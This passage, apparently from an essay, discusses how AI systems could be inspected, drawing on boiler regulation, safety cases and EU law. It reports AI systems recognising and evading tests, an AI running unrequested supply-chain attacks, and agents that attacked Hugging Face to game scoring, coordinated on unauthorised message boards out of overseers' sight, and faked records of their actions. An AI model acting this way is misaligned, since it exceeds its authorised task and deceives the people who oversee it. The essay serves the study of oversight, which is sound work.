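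But a slower crash can be worse for passengers. An airbag inflates only if the car slows sharply enough, so in a crash just below that threshold the passenger has only a seat belt. In the 1990s, airbags in American cars also killed some children and small adults in slow crashes they would probably have survived otherwise. A car that hits a pole at 25 miles an hour takes the whole force on a narrow part of its front, which a crash into a flat barrier doesn't test. The test of the 10-metre beam had the same problem, since an evenly spread load couldn't show that the beam would carry a machine at its midpoint.

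The example is therefore less clear-cut than Stanovsky and colleagues suggest, but their argument still holds, because knowing the causes helps engineers handle exceptions. Engineers know that an airbag must inflate very fast and that a child may sit too close to it, so American regulators could add tests with child-sized dummies near the airbag. Nobody can list the thresholds inside a language model in this way.

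Drug trials are a weaker example. Psychiatrists prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it worked. If researchers decide at random which patients get a drug, they can show that it helps without explaining how. They still need some reason to think later patients will resemble those in the trial, but that is much less than a theory of how the drug works. Without a causal theory, regulators can still learn something from tests, but they need more tests and learn less from them.

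### What a random sample can establish

Suppose families try the toy at home, and an inspector draws 3,000 of their children's requests at random. If the toy handles all of them safely, the 3/T bound puts its failure rate below one request in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. The calculation works for anything that answers requests, however little the inspector knows about it.

Stanovsky and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that nobody can know whether a benchmark (a set of test questions) of any size indicates future behaviour. A random sample would also expose the "help" shortcut, which the six requests don't reveal because somebody chose them to hide it. If one request in 50 asked for help with something harmless, the sample would contain about 60 such requests, and the toy would refuse them all.

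Random samples are much less useful for finding rare dangers. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and doesn't contain "help". A sample of 3,000 requests has a 74 percent chance of including none of these. Yet if the toys received a million requests a day, they would answer about 100 of them daily. The inspector could deliberately add dangerous requests, but would have to guess which kinds the network handles differently, which a causal theory would reveal.

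Developers can also spoil a test by repeating it. Stanovsky and colleagues point out that if people keep modifying a network until it passes, it may end up relying on quirks of the test. Repetition also gives a bad version more chances to pass by luck. A toy that fails on average once in 1,000 requests has about a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure. If its developers try 20 equally bad versions, each on a new sample, there is about a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. An inspector can avoid this by testing only the final version, once, on requests the developers haven't seen.

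Changes after the test are harder to allow for. The online post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* compares the problem to testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track and then driving it fast in cold rain. The car might be 99.99 percent reliable on the track and useless in the rain. Similarly, a popular video might raise the share of children making a particular request from one request in 10,000 to one in 100. If the toy answers that request badly, those failures become 100 times as common, although the toy hasn't changed. People who look for ways past its safeguards change the mix of requests even more.

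The physicist who wrote the post used to work at an engineering research firm and thinks engineers need a deep understanding of a system to predict how it will behave in conditions very different from the test. The physicist's former colleagues built a component for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there, but it worked the first time. In such projects, engineers record whether a part passes and also compare many measurements with their predictions, because a surprising measurement may be due to something their theory leaves out. Stanovsky and colleagues have a strong case here, since no random sample of conditions on Earth could have included the Sun's atmosphere.

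### Systems that recognise a test

A random sample can also mislead an inspector if the system behaves differently during tests. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, recounts an experiment with small computer programs that copied themselves and sometimes mutated. The researcher, Charles Ofria, wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. This worked for a while, but then copying speeds began to rise because the programs had evolved to recognise the inputs Ofria used in every test and stop copying when they received them.

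Any program that happened to stop when given the test inputs escaped deletion, without any intent to deceive. Developers could accidentally do something similar to a trained network if they retrain it whenever it misbehaves in a test and the tests look different from ordinary requests. Korzekwa also warns that an AI system whose goals conflict with people's would have a reason not to reveal them.

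If a system always recognises tests and behaves well in them, its test record will be spotless however often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Inspectors can make tests harder to recognise by using real requests and varying the inputs. They can also keep sampling the system's behaviour after release, though by then it may already have done harm.

Volkswagen built this kind of behaviour into its diesel cars on purpose. The cars' software recognised official emissions tests and fully reduced pollution only during them. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads. Someone with the source code could also have looked for the instructions responsible. A trained network has no such instructions, although a feature like the "toxic persona" might give some warning.

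### A person behind every decision

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators sort uses of AI by how serious a malfunction would be, instead of testing networks. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices or border control, no trained network could act on its own, however well it did in tests. A person would have to oversee it and be accountable for the outcome. In uses such as games and spam filters, users would see warnings, like those on cigarette packets, about how the network might fail.

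This is sensible if the person can judge the network's suggestions. A doctor, for example, can compare a network's reading of an X-ray with their own. But someone who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may stop reading them, and Stanovsky and colleagues admit that overseers could become a "rubber stamp". An inspector could test for this by mixing in some wrong suggestions and counting how many the overseer catches.

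We also rely on people without having a complete theory of them. A driving examiner knows little about the candidate's brain, watches for less than an hour, and can assume that the candidate is driving with unusual care. Stanovsky and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that the law holds people accountable, whereas punishment can't reform an AI system. Accountability explains why drivers take care, but not why a short test is evidence of how they drive. A better reply is that examiners have long experience of how people drive after they pass, while developers replace networks too quickly for anyone to gain comparable experience with any one network.

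### Steamboat boilers

People used steam boilers for decades before anyone could reliably explain why they exploded, so boilers are a good historical test of whether inspection works without a full theory. Nancy Leveson compared high-pressure steam engines with software in an essay that appears in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). The law review article *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) draws on the industrial revolution for lessons about regulating AI.

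In 1824, a boiler on the steamboat Aetna exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. The House of Representatives discussed barring high-pressure steamboat engines but had virtually no information about engines and boilers, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and the resolution went no further. A ban might have targeted the wrong boilers. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) notes that low-pressure boilers had caused more injuries by the early 1830s, though the number of injuries also depends on how many boilers of each kind were in use.

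An explosion on the Helen McGregor killed some 60 people in 1830, and the Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers ran experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular belief that boilers exploded because the water in them split into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. They also showed that a boiler could burst without a sudden rise in pressure. But the institute printed only 500 copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew about it.

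Congress passed its first steamboat inspection law in 1838, after an explosion on the Moselle killed 151 people. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law didn't specify what they should look for. Their only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent, and Langlois and colleagues found no measurable effect on safety.

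A second law, in 1852, gave inspectors a test. Once a year they had to fill each boiler with water and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The law also required an adequate water supply, iron plates stamped according to quality, and safety valves, one of them in a locked case. It shifted the cost of inspections from the owners to the government.

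Langlois and colleagues' figures imply that explosions fell from 16 in 1852 to five in 1853, even though traffic grew. Langlois and colleagues also extended the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the law.

| Year | Explosions per billion person-miles | Estimate without the 1852 law |
|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| 1855 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 1857 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1860 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

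From 1853 to 1860, the actual rate averaged a little over a third of the estimate. However, other things changed at about the same time. Shortly before the law, many owners had fitted pumps that supplied the boilers with water while a boat was docked, which was when most explosions happened. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from the Franklin Institute's findings. Explosions per person-mile had been falling since the 1820s, partly because boats carried more people. Langlois and colleagues suspect that research and its circulation did more for safety than regulation did.

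The two laws are still worth comparing. Under the earlier one, inspectors had no criteria, got their income from the owners, and achieved nothing measurable. The later law gave them a definite test and public funding, and their inspections probably prevented explosions. The new system also had failures. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how engineers resisted one safety device that the Treasury introduced.

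### Why the pressure test worked

The stress in a boiler's wall is roughly the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness of the wall. A typical river boiler was 42 inches in diameter, with walls a quarter of an inch thick. At 110 pounds per square inch, the stress is 9,240 pounds per square inch, or about 64 MPa. During the test it rises to about 96 MPa.

If corrosion then thins the wall evenly by a third, ordinary running causes a stress of 96 MPa, which the boiler already withstood in the test. The test therefore left a margin for a year's decay, even if the inspector couldn't predict how fast the iron would corrode.

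The inspector could rely on continuity, because a boiler that holds 165 pounds per square inch will hold 110 on the same day. The test didn't cover iron that the fire had weakened after the water got too low, so the law required enough water. People on the rivers couldn't explain why low water caused explosions, but they knew from experience that it did, and that was enough for inspectors to act on.

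### Insurers and the boiler code

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, both insured and inspected boilers. Since it had to pay for explosions, a careless inspection could cost it money. Similar firms existed in Britain, and Marten, the chief engineer of one, collected the lessons of past accidents in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872). Fressoz, in *Political economy of safety standards*, finds that these insurers had far more resources than the French officials who enforced state standards.

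Boiler explosions remained common in America. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, from March 1881, reports that the Hartford company counted 170 explosions in 1880, which killed 259 people and injured 555. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), founded that year, counts 159. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* reports over 2,000 explosions in the society's first decade and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That is at least one explosion a year for every 500 boilers, compared with one collapse a year for every 8,500 bridges. These totals can't show whether insurers' inspections worked, because they mix insured and uninsured boilers, and typical pressures rose from 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 80 in 1890.

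On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Inspectors had examined the boiler's interior about a year earlier and its exterior a month earlier, according to the New England Historical Society. Both examinations could have missed a crack hidden between overlapping plates.

Massachusetts then adopted rules for boilers, and ASME published a national code in 1915, dated 1914. The 114-page code set standards for design, construction, inspection and testing. Some manufacturers opposed the code's pressure limits, and a Philadelphia engineer accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. Inspectors could now check whether a boiler was built properly before it was used.

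Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022) reports that catastrophic explosions are now extremely rare, and that for many decades designers and operators made progress mostly by learning from accidents. Materials, design rules and inspection improved together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Claims Journal's *Experts Question Missouri City’s Boiler Standards After Blast* (2017) reports a fatal explosion in St Louis, a city exempt from Missouri's inspection law, but a single explosion can't show how much inspection contributed either.

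### How AI systems differ from boilers

Inspectors of AI systems can adopt some of this by not depending on the makers for their income, working from written criteria, and keeping records of failures. Experiments are also cheaper than they were for the Franklin Institute, which lost a boiler each time it blew one up. AI researchers can copy a network and run destructive tests on the copy.

But nobody has an AI equivalent of the boiler pressure test, where passing at high pressure covers lower pressures too. An AI toy that refuses a cleverly disguised request for bomb instructions may still answer a direct one. Unlike a boiler, an AI system may also recognise that it is being inspected. Its failures can be harder to notice than a boiler explosion, since bad advice about a loan may go unnoticed for years.

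River steamboats had also settled on a standard type of engine and boiler by the late 1830s, so experience with one helped boiler inspectors judge the next. AI insurers have less experience to draw on. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes an insurance market that is only now emerging, while some insurers exclude AI risks from their policies. If insurers can't estimate how often a system will fail, they will struggle to charge safer makers less.

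### Whether inspection comes too late

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician, advised Japanese manufacturers in 1950 to stop depending on inspection for quality. Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* applies his advice to AI. The essay argues that tests and filters catch failures only after a network has produced them, and that developers should change the conditions inside the network that cause the failures. Its author is promoting a product meant to do this, but the essay gives no results for it.

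Deming objected to dependence on inspection, and a factory can both prevent faults and inspect for them. If one boiler in ten has a dangerous fault when it leaves the workshop and inspectors catch nine out of ten of these, one boiler in 100 reaches a customer with a fault. If the makers then cut faults to one in 100, the same inspectors let through only one in 1,000. A reader similarly replied in a comment on the essay that mature industries combine careful design with monitoring and later oversight. Deming's advice is also hard to follow for trained networks, because preventing faults requires knowing what causes them.

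Korzekwa thinks the usual approach to product safety is poorly suited to AI, partly because nobody can yet reliably evaluate a finished system and partly because an inspection just before release may come too late. A faulty brake endangers few people until the car is on the road, but a capable AI system with internet access could do damage while its developers are still training or testing it.

This is a good argument against inspecting only the finished product. It is also a reason to start inspecting earlier, by examining how developers confine a system during training and who can stop a test. Korzekwa accepts that rules like those for other products may help alongside other measures.

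### Assuring the whole system

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the safety of critical systems, agree in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that common tests of AI systems give very low confidence, because no theory connects the results to behaviour in use. But they argue that safety is a property of a whole system in its surroundings, so inspectors should look beyond the network. American regulators, for example, certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and assess software only as part of a particular aircraft.

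Engineers can often keep a system safe without understanding everything inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity are enough to monitor a reactor's core. A *guard*, a simpler and thoroughly checked mechanism, can then act if the measurements leave the safe range. The payroll firm's £200 limit is a guard.

Stanovsky and colleagues unintentionally give an example of how a guard can help. They say that no known method can efficiently prove that a large language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input. A guard makes this proof unnecessary, because an ordinary program can capitalise the first letter of each sentence before anyone reads the output.

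*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) turns this into a general recommendation to treat the network as an untrusted component and check it from outside. Inspection can then be useful without a predictive model of the network, at least where engineers can build a guard, because the inspector can examine the guard's code, its design record and the proof that it enforces the limit.

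Guards also need the right limits. Bloomfield and Rushby blame accidents involving modern aircraft on the safety requirements for their systems. They say that none has come from a failure to verify that the systems met those requirements. Before two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, nobody had properly dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed. An inspector therefore has to ask which dangers the designers considered, as well as whether the guard works.

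Bloomfield and Rushby concede that their approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose assistants, because people can't easily specify correct behaviour or check for it. A guard might need AI to recognise a bad answer, and the inspector would then have another trained network to examine.

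## What inspectors of AI systems can check now

Even if nobody can build a guard for a general-purpose assistant, an inspector can still examine the developers' design record, test how the system behaves, look at the mechanisms inside the network, check how the developers work, and follow what happens once people use the system. These inspections need different kinds of access, and some have no agreed standard for passing.

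### Design records

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that assess whether someone can repay a loan or help employers choose between applicants, to keep records similar to a bridge designer's. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, these developers must document "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", describe the unintended outcomes they can foresee, and keep test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

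Annex XI covers general-purpose networks, which the Act calls "general-purpose AI models". The law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, has the same wording about design choices, rationale and assumptions. Developers must also record the number of weights, the computing they used, and how they obtained and selected the training data. For the most capable networks, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", they must add their evaluation methods and results.

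The duties in Annex XI have applied since August 2025. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. A system on the market before the relevant date generally needs an Annex IV record only if its developers later change its design significantly. A bank that buys a network in 2026 to assess borrowers could therefore use it for years without anyone having to write down why it works as it does.

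Developers of general-purpose networks must give their record to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities on request, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page. Those who publish a network's weights under an open licence are exempt, unless the network poses systemic risk. The public has no right to see the record, but developers must publish a summary of the training content. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published this summary nor joined informal talks about complying.

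An inspector with the full record can check whether a stranger could follow it. In Miami, investigators found no reason on file for FIGG's choice of the lower sliding force. If an AI company left medical websites out of its training data, an inspector should be able to find out why from the record. But even with a complete record of the training, an inspector may be unable to predict how the network will behave, as the fine-tuning of GPT-4o on bad advice showed.

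The public can see much less than the AI Office can. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 things they might disclose. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing, and how their systems are used and with what effects.

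The fall from 58 is hard to interpret because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies, including xAI. But most companies that appeared in both years lost points. Meta lost 29 and Mistral lost 37. Some of the losses occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for example, published how much computing it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index measures only what companies make public, so a company could keep an excellent design record and still score 14. Effort also affects the result, since companies that prepared their own reports for the researchers scored considerably higher.

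### Behaviour under test

No company in the index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A network may answer a question correctly after seeing the answer in training, so published results are hard to rely on without this information. Inspectors can avoid the problem by writing their own tests. To run them, they need at least *black-box access*, the ability to send the system requests and read its responses. They can compare the responses with the developer's behavioural guidelines or with a list of things the system must never do.

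The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. An earlier system, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

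The test applied the simple standard that a system should stay within the task it has been given. Astra's failures are strong evidence that it can break this rule, and inspectors can see that without a theory of the network. The failures don't show how often Astra would break the rule for ordinary customers, because the institute switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters meant to catch dangerous requests and actions. A perfect result would have been harder to interpret. Even after 100 clean runs, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 percent, and Astra might have recognised the simulation.

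Even this test needed more than black-box access, because someone with an ordinary account can't switch off the classifiers. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues had argued that inspectors should have *white-box access*, meaning access to the weights and to the network's activity as it runs. They also argued for access to documents, code, data and the developers' own test results.

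The one-weight payroll network shows why this helps. A tester who can see that the network only multiplies hours by 20 knows that it ignores overtime, while a tester with black-box access has to think of trying 45 hours to find out. Nobody can read a large network so easily, but an inspector with the weights can calculate how small changes to a request would affect the chance of a bad answer, and keep making the changes that raise it. Training uses much the same calculation. The inspector can also fine-tune a copy of the network to see whether an ability that seems to be missing is only suppressed.

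Developers reasonably object to releasing a network's weights, because anyone who stole them could run the network without any safeguards. Casper and colleagues suggested that inspectors could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that performs their calculations without releasing the weights.

European law has since gone a long way in this direction. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand a network's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer turn off any logging that would track what the inspectors do, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train the network to answer them.

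### Inside the network

An inspector with the weights can also look for signs of a known fault, such as activity in the "toxic persona" feature. The main difficulty is that no standard specifies how active a feature may be before people should stop using the network, in the way that a welding code specifies how large a crack is acceptable. Even low activity in the feature would be little evidence that the network has no other faults.

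Inspectors can more easily read a system's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a task before acting. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision) in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI systems and data. The agents' chains of thought were very useful afterwards. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied their reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found that many agents had written that the attack was outside their task and then joined it.

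The agents also wrote openly about faking the record of their actions, apparently because they didn't expect the test's scoring system to read their reasoning. This openness may not last. METR thinks it may be partly because OpenAI tries to avoid training its systems on their chains of thought. If developers rewarded systems for innocent-looking reasoning, the systems might produce it while still misbehaving. A clean chain of thought is therefore better evidence when the inspector also knows how the developers trained the system.

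### The developers' process

To inspect how developers work, an outsider needs internal documents and interviews with staff, and perhaps permission to attend the meetings where managers decide whether to release a system. Often the company wrote the standard that the inspector checks its work against. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a framework in May to explain how its safety practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice. An inspector could check whether OpenAI carried out the assessments it describes, and whether anyone acted on the results.

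Which systems such a document covers matters as much as what it promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers systems that the company has released. It also covers, "in some cases", systems that only the company uses, where the danger is that they might get around human oversight. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research system that OpenAI didn't intend to release. An inspector who examined only released products would have missed that system, as Korzekwa's criticism of product-safety rules would suggest.

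If a company passes this kind of inspection, the public learns that it kept its promises, though the inspector may still think they were too weak. Steamboat inspectors in 1838 had no criteria to apply, while an AI inspector who is limited to the company's own framework has only the criteria that the company wrote for itself.

### Systems in use

Once people are using a system, inspectors can compare incident reports, complaints and logs with what the developer said the system would do. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable networks to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

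Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that companies had sent in their reports but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

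On 6 November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and which ones had affected Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new systems were becoming harder to monitor.

A company that reports no incidents may have a safe system or poor monitoring. An inspector could test the monitoring by staging a harmless breach, perhaps with an agent that leaves its test environment and writes a file to a computer the inspector controls. If nobody at the company notices within a week, the lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

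### A short safety case

Evidence from all these inspections can go into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use it to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

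The payroll firm could write one for the network that proposes corrections to employees' pay:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The network can't change any employee's pay by more than £200 in a week |
| Argument | It can change pay only by sending corrections to the guard, which rejects any that would take the employee's total for the week above £200 |
| Evidence | A formal proof of the guard's code, a list of accounts that can write to the payroll database, and a month's log in which the guard approved every change |
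| Weakest assumption | The network has no other way to change the database |

A reviewer can argue with each row. The word "total" matters, because a guard that checked each correction separately would allow ten corrections of £150, which add up to £1,500. The claim also covers only one employee, so in a firm with 500 employees the network could misdirect £100,000 in a week without breaking the limit, and somebody has to decide whether that is acceptable.

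The reviewer should spend most of their time on the weakest assumption, which is that the network can't bypass the guard. The log shows only that it didn't do so for a month. The reviewer might ask a security specialist to try to reach the database using only what the network can access. The specialist might find, for example, that the network shares a folder with the payroll program and that the folder contains that program's password.

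Safety cases can fail if the people who write them have already decided that the system is safe. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork. A well-organised safety case can still be wrong, but its organisation should help a sceptical reader find the mistake.

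In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to provide a safety case before they could continue a frontier training run, one that produces the most advanced systems. The requirement, which is still only a proposal, would move the review to before release, when the system may already be capable of harm. Writing the safety case would be difficult because developers would have to make claims about a network that was still changing. Much would also depend on who could reject the case, because the developers who write it have usually already spent a great deal on the training run.

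### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's test in July 2026 also depended on the assumption that its agents were isolated from one another. But the agents all got software packages from the same internal store, and they found that they could leave messages there. According to METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

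OpenAI researchers told METR that these systems had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anyone keeping a safety case for the test up to date would have had a reason to question the weak assumption and revise the case two months before the attack.

METR's investigation was the AI equivalent of the inquiries in Kansas City and Miami, though much smaller. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's systems, worth about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

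The inspectors had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied transcripts from a much larger set of agents that had used the board. METR checked the new set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But small parts of many transcripts were missing, so METR believed it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

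These records let METR explain much of what had happened. Many of the test's tasks were accidentally impossible, so the agents looked for ways to fool the scoring system. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They also spent a lot of effort trying to get past a check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had no such check in place.

In Kansas City, investigators had no calculations and had to test pieces of the wreckage. METR had a very detailed account of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but not of how training had made them likely to do it. That question was out of scope, and OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main system. The NTSB would have been in a similar position in Miami if it had watched film of the bridge collapsing but had agreed not to examine FIGG's calculations.

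METR's assessment also didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach or the planned repairs. METR couldn't test whether the main system would behave the same way again, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

The agents had tampered with some of the evidence METR examined, a problem that bridge investigators don't have. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained faked records of actions. All the fakes METR found were small experiments, but it couldn't rule out more skilful fakes.

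The amount of evidence was also a problem. Reading every transcript would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work if each had only a million tokens, and many were several times longer. METR therefore relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although the same system had run about 5 percent of the agents under investigation. Sol made errors, once overlooking a large amount of data, and it sometimes accepted an agent's flattering account of its own actions. METR said it couldn't rule out that Sol had lied. An independent check should at least have used a different company's system alongside Sol.

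OpenAI also set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR says that, except where noted, the removals didn't affect anything important to its conclusions. It also admits that a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its decisions about wording and redaction. Unlike the steamboat inspectors of 1838, whom the owners paid, METR took no payment from the company it was inspecting, but it still needed OpenAI's invitation.

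One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's terms in a comment and called for "NTSB-level access". The reader thought lawmakers should consider requiring it after serious incidents if companies wouldn't offer it. METR also wants investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full inquiry would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's repairs would fix the cause. Such an inquiry might take weeks or months, which is not unreasonable given that the NTSB published its main report on the Miami bridge the year after the collapse.

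### Legal duties and promises

METR had no legal right to enter OpenAI's offices. Some public authorities now have legal powers over AI companies, while other arrangements still depend on the companies' goodwill.

| Arrangement | Status | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose networks | Law, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Records, answers to questions and access to the network on demand |
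| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Law, in force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents |
| Illinois's audits | Law, with audits from 2028 | Audits of AI developers |
| White House accord | Promise | An external auditor |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's pledges | Promise | Evaluators who work inside the company |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a network off the market before opening formal proceedings. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the company or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months.

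Under these powers, the AI Office may evaluate a network if the company's documents are not enough to show that it is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. This is not a regular inspection like the twice-yearly boiler examinations. The office normally starts by asking questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the first formal requests went out within a month of the powers taking effect and covered, among other subjects, the use of outside experts to test systems. The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed in November, and Virkkunen said that investigations were also possible.

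The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers often. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If approving an AI system took the 75 man-months that Llewelyn and Wickens estimated for an operating system, 36 people could approve five or six a year, provided they did nothing else. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers and politicians complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing and test results.

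California relies more on disclosure. Its law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Inspectors and journalists can hold a company to its published framework, though the company chooses much of what goes into it. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and their value will depend largely on the criteria and who pays the auditors.

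President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on advanced AI at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that ignores its auditor's findings may be embarrassed but won't face a European-style fine for breaking this promise.

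Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators could see decisions as people make them, and might examine the training runs that METR's agreement excluded. Before they start, someone needs to settle who chooses what they examine, whether the company can edit their findings, and what happens if the company refuses their request to stop a training run.
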